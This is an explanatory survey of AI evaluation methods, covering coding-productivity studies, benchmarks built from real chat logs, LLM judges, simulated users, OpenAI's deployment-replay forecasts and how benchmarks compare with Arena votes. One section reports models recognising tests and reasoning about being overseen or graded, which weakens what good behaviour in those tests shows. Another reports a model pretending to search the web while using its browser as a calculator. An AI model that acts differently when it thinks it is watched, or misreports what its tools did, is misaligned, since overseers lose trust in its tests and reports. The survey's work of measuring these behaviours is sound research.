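A pull request is only a step towards software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub through several stages of their work. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same week could have been misleading, since some apparent non-adopters might have been using AI privately.

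The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on their own.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

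A company could truthfully report any of these figures as the effect of AI on its programmers. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort such as reviewing and planning. If output from the previous stage grows by a factor *A* and everything else stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

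Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%, and *σ* measures how easily more code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by only 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%, because someone still has to decide which changes belong together and whether they work.

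Demirer and colleagues also looked for gains among users. The number of new apps rose on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, though only slightly on one of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need longer to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

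As in He and colleagues' study, programmers chose when to adopt AI, and matching can't remove every difference between adopters and their matches. Someone might start using an agent because they have just begun a large project. The researchers checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and that adopting ordinary programming tools did not produce the same pattern. These checks make the results more credible, but they don't make using AI independent of wanting to use it, as METR's random assignment does.

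Estimates based on the volume of code require even more assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His conclusion assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

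### How far the experiments apply today

All the experiments with an answer key used models that companies have since replaced. The Oxford study took place in late 2024 and appeared in February 2026, when stronger models were available. We can't infer from its figures how well people would do with a model from late 2026. But the tested models already named relevant conditions about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge alone would have helped little. To help people more, a newer model would need to ask better questions and make the most important advice harder to miss.

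Two 2026 studies tested newer models on related problems, though without patients. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on how urgently someone needs care. The models' accuracy was 63.6% on exam-style prompts and 70.1% on messages worded as a patient might word them. So ordinary language doesn't necessarily confuse a model, but real patients often leave out information the model needs, which researchers can include when they write a message from a prepared case.

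*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) focuses on that missing information. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors had already reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking a history, before any examination or tests. The researchers tested whether current models ask key questions first and correct unsafe plans, with and without a short instruction to do so. Both are sensible things to measure given the Oxford transcripts, but only another trial with members of the public could show whether better questions lead to better decisions.

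Lack of training is a stronger objection to some of the experiments than to others. A public health chatbot has to work for people who have never learned to use it, so the Oxford participants were the right people to test. Practice could matter more for professionals. Only 44% of METR's first group had used Cursor before, although their results showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. He and colleagues found that output kept rising as programmers used AI more, but busy programmers also use it more, so this doesn't prove that practice raised output.

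The tasks were also artificial in some studies. Oxford participants described an illness from a script. A person who is really ill can feel the symptoms and has much more reason to be careful, but may also be frightened or confused, so the script could have made the results worse or better than in real life. The Oxford researchers also used the models through an API rather than a chat service. ChatBench workers had little reason beyond the 10 cents to care about a rounding problem. METR's tasks were real, but its programmers could withhold the ones that mattered most to them.

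Realistic experiments are expensive. ChatBench's main study cost about $3,250 in basic pay for 650 people. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 in total, and its estimate had a confidence interval 37 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many tasks and cost nearly $300,000, and the result would still apply only to the tools available at the time.

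METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would prevent them from withholding individual tasks. But programmers who refuse to do half of their work without AI are even less likely to join a trial that might require them to do all of it without AI.

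## Turning real conversations into repeatable tests

Trials with people cost too much to repeat for every new model. A cheaper approach is to save real requests, give the same ones to each model and score the replies by a fixed procedure. The tenant would send the message about her dog to a live service only once, but a saved copy could be used to test this year's models and next year's.

### From a conversation to a test item

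Building such a test usually takes five steps:

1. Collect conversations from people who agree to share them.
2. Remove personal data.
3. Choose which requests to keep.
4. Run every model on those requests.
5. Score the replies, with an answer key if there is one and otherwise usually with an LLM judge.

Each of the first three steps can make the test less like real use. People with embarrassing or confidential problems may refuse to share them. Software can remove the landlord's name from the tenant's message without harm, but if it also removes her state, her question no longer has a definite answer. And whoever chooses the requests relies on their own idea of a good test, which may not match what people most often need.

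### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Two public collections supply much of the material. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free chatbots running on OpenAI's models to anyone who let them record and publish the conversations. Users had to accept an agreement and confirm a second message before they could chat. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in at least ten languages, and replaced network addresses with codes. They acknowledge that someone could still use the codes and browser details to link one person's conversations.

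In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published conversations from the early Arena site, where users consented by accepting the terms of use. The team tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, but kept unsafe ones for research.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
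| Network addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in about half of the conversations |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| Average length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |

Neither collection is a representative sample of what people ask. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, about 62% were requests for help with writing or similar tasks, while most topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M concerned coding and software. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found many near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats that collection as a record of evaluation sessions, because its users were probing and comparing models.

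A larger collection isn't necessarily better. WildChat has grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only those from before September 2024. After that, daily conversation counts have huge spikes, and much of the traffic in them doesn't look like people chatting.

### How WildBench and Arena-Hard choose and score requests

WildBench draws on conversations from WildChat. Zhao and colleagues withheld 14,743 of them from the public release for this benchmark, so developers who train on the public collection don't automatically train on the test. An LLM judge scores each reply using a checklist written for that task. For the tenant's message, the checklist might include whether the reply asks which state she lives in, questions whether three days is enough notice, and says where she can get legal help.

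Arena-Hard uses prompts submitted to Arena. For its first version, Arena-Hard-200, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how well each prompt would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They selected 200 high-quality, challenging prompts, counting a prompt as challenging if a good reply had to combine several kinds of knowledge and skill, such as a request to explain gravity to a 10-year-old. In the later version, which Singh and colleagues used in their training experiment, a judge compares each reply with one from a reference model.

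Zheng and colleagues reported that Arena-Hard-200 revealed a clear gap between proprietary and open models. That result is dated, since it compares models from 2023, but the way they selected prompts still matters because filtering changes what a test can measure. In their audit, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave Arena partial credit for four of the eight qualities of an interaction, and Arena-Hard for only one. Filtering Arena's requests into a fixed test lost the credit for handling vague requests, remembering what the user said earlier and maintaining a shared understanding. For example, a filter for clear, demanding prompts might discard the tenant's message because it doesn't say which state she lives in, even though she needs the model to notice that omission.

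### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge can be too generous about one aspect of a reply and too strict about another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop, talk to an AI agent and rate the experience. GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. Its scores were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's length for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% of the scale's length overall. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so no single correction would fix both errors.

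A judge model may also favour other models from the company that made it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had an OpenAI model look for bad behaviour in replies by 15 models from four companies. They warn that it might judge other OpenAI models too leniently. When they repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge, but both judges are OpenAI models and could share a bias towards the company's models.

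The difficulty grows as models improve. Arena found that LLM judges struggle to choose between two strong replies to a hard prompt when neither is clearly better. A model trained on Arena users' votes predicted their preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. That doesn't necessarily make it better at judging whether a reply is true, since voters miss errors too.

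### AutoEvals: rankings without new votes

On 30 July 2026, Arena began using such trained models to rank new releases before people have voted on them. It calls the results AutoEvals. The underlying reward model has learned from millions of votes to give any reply a score, and Arena uses it in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from the site, along with replies that other models gave.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
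3. The reward model scores both replies and turns the difference into a probability that the new model's reply would win.
4. Arena combines these artificial votes with people's votes on other models and computes the ranking in the usual way.

The third step works like the Bradley–Terry formula, with odds of *e*^(difference in scores). If the new model's reply scores 2.0 and the older model's scores 1.2, the odds in the new model's favor are *e*^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, so it gets 0.69 of a win. The whole process takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

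Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and ranking models released later. The ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the one from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always did. This is good evidence that AutoEval can sort strong models from weak ones, but it is less useful at the top, where only a few points separate the models.

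In AutoEvals, no person reads the new reply. The reward model was trained only on people's reactions to earlier models, so it has to predict how they will react to an unfamiliar style or ability. Arena acknowledges that people's preferences keep changing, and Chen and colleagues' evidence of rising standards suggests that old votes can go out of date quickly. A high AutoEval score would also mean less if the developer had trained its model to score well with a similar reward model.

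### Why replaying a conversation isn't the same as having one

Stored requests work best for conversations with one question and one answer, because in longer conversations the user's later messages depend on the model's replies.

Suppose the first chatbot replied to the tenant with a question about where she lives, and she answered "Ohio". A researcher now gives her opening message to a newer model, which replies with a general explanation of notice periods. The tenant would probably respond to this by asking whether three days is enough, but her next stored message is "Ohio", which doesn't fit the new reply.

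The researcher can avoid the mismatch by keeping the old chatbot's replies and having the new model write only the last one. The conversation then makes sense, but the new model is continuing a conversation that another model shaped. The test won't show whether the new model would have asked a better question or misled the tenant at the beginning.

For tasks with a definite goal, a judge that knows the goal can answer the model's questions. Yue and colleagues had six models rebuild webpages from deliberately incomplete descriptions. In each of 20 rounds, the model produced a version and asked one yes/no question, which a judge answered by looking at the original page. All six models did better than with a single round, but the gains varied. Grok-4.1-fast rose from 53.2 to 57.1 points, while Kimi-k2 rose only from 48.9 to 49.0. This method measures whether a model asks useful questions, which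 a replay can't measure. But it needs a hidden target that determines every answer, so it can't simulate what someone like a worried tenant would write next.

### Simulated users

The usual remedy is to have a language model play the user. Researchers give it a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and it writes new messages in response to the tested model's replies. In ChatBench, an untrained simulator predicted people's results poorly, and four studies from 2026 found that simulated users still differ from real ones in many ways.

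Zhou and colleagues' comparison is the most direct, because people and 31 simulators did the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. GPT-4o's behaviour as the customer suggests why.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
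| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators typically gave their full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent had less to find out than it would with a real customer, who might say only that she needs help with a return. Simulators were also less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

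Better instructions don't easily fix these problems. Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. When they told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. That experiment covered only 50 tasks, so a better prompt may still exist. The people were paid to play a part, and real customers with a missing refund might be even less patient.

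The choice of model to simulate the user can change a test's result as much as a new version of the tested model might. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as a shop's agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks. On the hardest ones, where the agent had failed every time with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Part of this gap is probably chance, because the researchers judged each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs. An agent that can do a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks it always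 failed in simulation were ones it could sometimes do.

The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, since everyone drew from the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results were also further from the second group's results, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first group. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

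Two more studies compared simulated conversations with real ones from the public collections. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulators the goals of 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompts alone averaged between 309 and 2,102. Those six also revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more than real users did. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and behaved more like real users, although it averaged only 90 words.

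*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sorts user behaviour into 500 types and measures how much the frequencies of those types differ between real and simulated users. A score of 0 would mean that every type was equally common in both groups. Two sets of real users, compared with each other, scored 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. The best of 24 simulators scored 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and larger models were not consistently better. Combining simulators with different habits matched real users' behaviour more closely than using either one alone.

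Both of these studies probably overstate the simulators' faults somewhat. The real users had talked to chatbots from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated ones talked to newer models that may have given them less to complain about. Zhou and colleagues' study doesn't have this problem, and it still found simulated users too easy to please. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

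### Predicting a new model's behaviour from past conversations

A company with its own chat service can draw on far more recent conversations than any public collection contains. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company has an unreleased model write the next reply in stored ChatGPT conversations. The conversations come only from people who allow their data to be used to improve OpenAI's models, and software first removes identifying details. Another model checks each new reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and OpenAI uses the rate of each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

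The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also covers behaviours whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.

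For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model gave a better forecast than the replays for 9 of the 20 behaviours, and the replays were no more accurate on average. The replays helped mainly when a behaviour became more or less common, which is when a company most needs a warning. Even then, they could be badly wrong. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test system and the live one, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

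The company's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. The paper specifies that the researchers changed their method after the model's release, then fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates. That is much better than fitting predictions to known results, though not quite the same as publishing a forecast before release.

Replays can't reliably find very rare failures. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI replays just one reply, so the method also can't show how a conversation would have developed. Nor does it measure whether users will find the new model more helpful.

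Agents are also risky to test, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. When that model had little to work from, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to other services.

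Outsiders can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase given that the data was two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for agent-related behaviours, which WildChat's short chats hardly cover. An independent auditor could therefore use WildChat to learn something useful about ordinary chat, but not much about agents.

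### When models recognise a test

Models are also less likely to recognise a test if it is built from real conversations rather than invented. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will break the rule in only 0.1% of them, so it will look ten times safer than it is. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, for instance if it treats its actions as having no consequences.

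Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of those from traditional tests. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made the traditional tests easy to identify.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) reports a broader study of 12 models. All of them could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though none perfectly, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. The study counts WildBench requests as real use because real people wrote them. A benchmark made from real conversations may therefore be harder to recognise as a test than an ordinary one, at least until its questions end up in training data.

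The models were partly detecting which model had written the replies. Every model, including Claude's competitors, rated conversations with Claude as more like real use, and replacing the last few messages didn't remove the difference. Researchers who take their tests from one model and their real conversations from another could therefore mistake a difference in writing style for an ability to recognise tests.

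Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on how often it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Williams and colleagues therefore searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted thoughts about how people were overseeing or grading it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks. They also seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave with real users.

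## Where the two methods agree and disagree

Benchmarks and users' votes tend to rank models similarly when the models differ widely in quality. The rankings agree less about the strongest models, which people most often have to choose between.

### What the correlation studies found

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with people's judgments of four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters). Paid annotators read a conversation with one of these models next to one with GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. The prompts ranged from how to make minestrone to how to ask a neighbour more nicely to stop parking in your space. At least three people judged each of the 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples.

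Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' ratings. On safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest replies, models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. For open question answering and help with language, there was no clear relationship between scores and ratings.

Four models are very few for comparing benchmarks with human ratings. Two unrelated tests would put four models in the same order one time in 24. The 160 benchmarks and 55 human ratings form 8,800 pairs, so chance alone could produce more than 360 perfect matches. The models also came from one family and differed mainly in size, so anything that grows with size, such as electricity use, would correlate with the ratings.

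Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, and they interpret the largest as general ability. The small sample explains why there are only three. Four models can't produce more, because once a test's average is subtracted, any three models' scores determine the fourth. The study is reasonable evidence that larger Llama 2 models did better on both kinds of measure, but weak evidence about which benchmarks predict what people like.

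In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) had many more models to work with. They collected questions that people had written on the web and matched each one with the most similar question from an existing benchmark. This gave them 4,000 questions with answer keys and a mix of topics close to what people ask. They also selected a harder set of 1,000. The table shows how well the rankings matched Arena's in spring 2024.

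| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | 0.96 |
| MixEval | 0.93 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 0.78 |
| MATH: harder mathematics | 0.50 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions from Google searches | 0.37 |
| MBPP: short programs | 0.28 |

Every model behind these figures is obsolete, but the pattern is still useful. BoolQ's questions came from real people, yet its ranking bore little resemblance to Arena's, so realistic questions aren't enough to make a benchmark agree with Arena. A low correlation with Arena doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed. MBPP's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with that of another programming test, which suggests that MBPP measured programming well and that programming had limited influence on Arena's overall ranking.

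### Why agreement is weaker among the best models

The coefficients in the table are Spearman rank correlations. To calculate one, take each model's rank in both lists, square the difference and add up the squares:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. As with Kendall's tau, identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

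Ni and colleagues list 34 models that also had Arena ratings. Across all 34, Spearman's *ρ* between the MixEval and Arena ranks is 0.93. Among the ten with the highest Arena ratings, the squared differences between the ranks add up to 56, so *ρ* is 1 − 336/990, or 0.66. Someone who saw only the higher figure would expect MixEval to match Arena's order among the top ten much more closely than it does.

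The main reason is that the best models are close together. The 34 models covered 360 points on Arena and the top ten covered only 109. Suppose each method's score is the model's general ability plus a deviation peculiar to that method. If ability has a standard deviation of *s* and the deviations have a standard deviation of *e*, the correlation between the two methods is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With *e* at 20 points and *s* at 80, the correlation is 0.94. Among leading models, *s* might be only 20, which would lower the correlation to 0.5 even though neither method had become less accurate.

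Harder questions can restore some of the agreement. Among the same ten models, MixEval-Hard's correlation with Arena was 0.92, perhaps because the best models were already getting about 88% on the ordinary version. Ten models is a small sample, though, and one model can affect the result a lot. Qwen-Max ranked fourth on MixEval and ninth on Arena, which accounts for 25 of the 56 points of squared difference in rank between the two.

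### The standings in September 2026

In the week ending 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking with 1,507 ± 5, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model at half the price per token, scored 1,505 ± 4. A two-point lead means Fable 5 should win about 50.3% of the votes between the two.

Benchmarks do separate the two models. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* (2026) puts Fable 5 ahead on all three tests it lists for both: Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and GDPval-AA. SWE-bench Verified deserves little weight because it contains faulty and leaked tasks. GDPval-AA is a more demanding test in which agents carry out realistic professional work. Fable 5 took first place on it with 1,932 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model in June.

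The evidence from the Intelligence Index is less direct. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, had scored 49 when version 4.0 of the index came out. Both scores are averages of ten tests, so they probably come from the same version. Some of the 16-point gap reflects improvements already made in Opus 4.6.

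The comparison is cleaner for three newer models, because Artificial Analysis (2026) published their index scores on 1 September, the same week as the Arena rankings. Arena ranks models separately on front-end coding, in which they build web pages.

| | Intelligence Index | Arena text | Arena front-end coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 1,504 ± 11 | 1,762 ± 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 1,493 ± 5 | 1,688 ± 8 |
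| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 1,507 ± 5 | 1,629 ± 8 |

Opus 5 ran at high effort in the text ranking and at maximum effort in the other two columns. Voters on text showed no clear preference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, although the two are four points apart on the index. In front-end coding, voters ranked all three models in the same order as the index, by wide margins. Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 there by 133 points, which means it wins about 68% of the time. Votes and tests agree on front-end coding, so their disagreement on text isn't simply a difference between people and tests.

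### Why text votes might miss an improvement

Many requests may be too easy to separate good models. Suppose Fable 5 beats Opus 4.6 on 70% of hard requests and wins half the time on the rest. The published margins allow a true lead of up to about 8 points, which means winning 51.2% of votes, so at most about 6% of requests could be hard. So small a share is possible for general chat but less likely for programming, and the two models were also level in Arena's coding ranking that week, at 1,551 ± 8 and 1,552 ± 6.

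Voters may also be unable to tell which reply is better. The tenant could see at once which of two web pages works, but not which of two answers about eviction law is right. The rankings fit this explanation, since Fable 5 leads Opus 4.7 by more in front-end work than in text. In early August, 凤凰网 listed Fable 5 at 1,630 in the front-end ranking. Opus 4.7 was tenth at 1,561, 69 points behind, and Opus 4.6 wasn't in the top ten. In the text ranking, the same version of Opus 4.7 was only 17 points behind Fable 5.

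Front-end coding is also harder for a model than most chat, so the contrast doesn't show whether visibility or difficulty matters more. Some improvements hardly show up in chat. For example, the ability to keep a long project on course is of little use in the short conversations typical of Arena.

None of these explanations accounts for Opus 5's text ranking. Opus 5 was about level with Fable 5 on the index, yet 12 points behind the older Opus 4.6 in the text ranking, with a margin of error of about 6. If requests were too easy, or voters couldn't judge the replies, Opus 5 and Opus 4.6 should have tied. Voters must have preferred something about the older model's replies. Style is an obvious candidate, and comparing the two models' positions with and without style control would be a sensible first check.

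Safety filters make Fable 5's results harder to interpret. Anthropic can send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which happened on about 8% of the index's tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged API requests were refused unless the tester had turned on this fallback. Some testers therefore tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others included its refusals and substitutions.

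Whether requests go to another model or are refused could affect votes too. If 5% of requests went to another model that won 45% of its comparisons instead of 50%, the Arena score would fall by about 2 points. If those requests were refused and the refusals always lost, the score would fall by about 17 points, enough to hide a substantial lead.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 most likely nearly tie because Fable 5's advantages rarely show in ordinary chat, and style and refusals may cancel part of the advantage that does show. For someone who mainly wants short answers to everyday questions, the tie may be the more useful result, since Opus 4.6 costs half as much.

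### When users see a difference that benchmarks miss

The reverse also happens. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) called Opus 5 and Fable 5 "effectively tied" on its index, at 61 and 60. They were also close on CursorBench 3.2, Cursor's coding benchmark, where *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 70% for Opus 5 and 70.5% for Fable 5.

Arena's voters put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 in front-end coding, by 75 points in early August and by 59 in early September. The September lead means Opus 5 should win about 58% of the time. In text, voters preferred Fable 5 by 14 points. Both gaps are larger than their margins of error, so the models were not interchangeable in either category, even though they tied on the index.

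Part of the tie came from averaging. On GDPval-AA v2, one of Artificial Analysis' agent tests, Opus 5 was more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5. The CursorBench result is harder to explain this way because CursorBench is also a coding test. Voters may reward a web page's visual design, which a test of software tasks doesn't score. They may also overlook a broken form on an attractive page, so their preference doesn't prove that Opus 5 writes better code.

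### Whether either method can keep up

Benchmark makers need tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and these are becoming slow and expensive to produce. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

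METR needed the new tasks because it had almost run out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would need.

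*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

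Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't necessarily show steady progress in its ability.

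Longer tasks don't solve the problem of scoring work that has no answer key. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

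In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that a "growing chasm" exists between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and progress on those has been fast. But when they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, so the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train for.

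The rejected papers are good evidence of a gap at the time of the test, but they don't show that the gap is growing. Showing that would require the same kind of review on successive models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, and those results will be more informative than the first round.

Companies' own work also suggests a gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark time horizons were 33 times as long as those on real internal work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Longer benchmark horizons are believable because real projects are messier than test tasks. The exact ratios are less reliable because staff choose which work to give a model, and the companies may not define success or task length as METR does.

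Live evaluation gets new and harder requests from users, so evaluators don't have to write them, but it still depends on people who can judge the replies. In early September only 15 points separated first from tenth place in Arena's text ranking. Expert review is one way to judge work that ordinary voters can't, though it is slow and expensive.

With both methods, updates also make old scores hard to use. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 scored 66 and 63 on the Intelligence Index on 1 September, but 53 and 51 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, apparently because the index had changed. In July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores in four rankings, including code and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

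### Which method answers which question

| Question | Best method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | A benchmark with a sound answer key | It covers only questions that someone has already answered |
| Does the model admit when it doesn't know? | A benchmark that scores a wrong answer below no answer | Results can change with the effort setting |
| Will it succeed every time? | Repeated attempts at the same stored tasks | Real requests vary more than the tasks do |
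| Do people like its replies? | Blind votes on people's own requests | Voters reward style and miss errors |
| Do people like using it? | An A/B test of ratings and return visits | Flattery can raise both |
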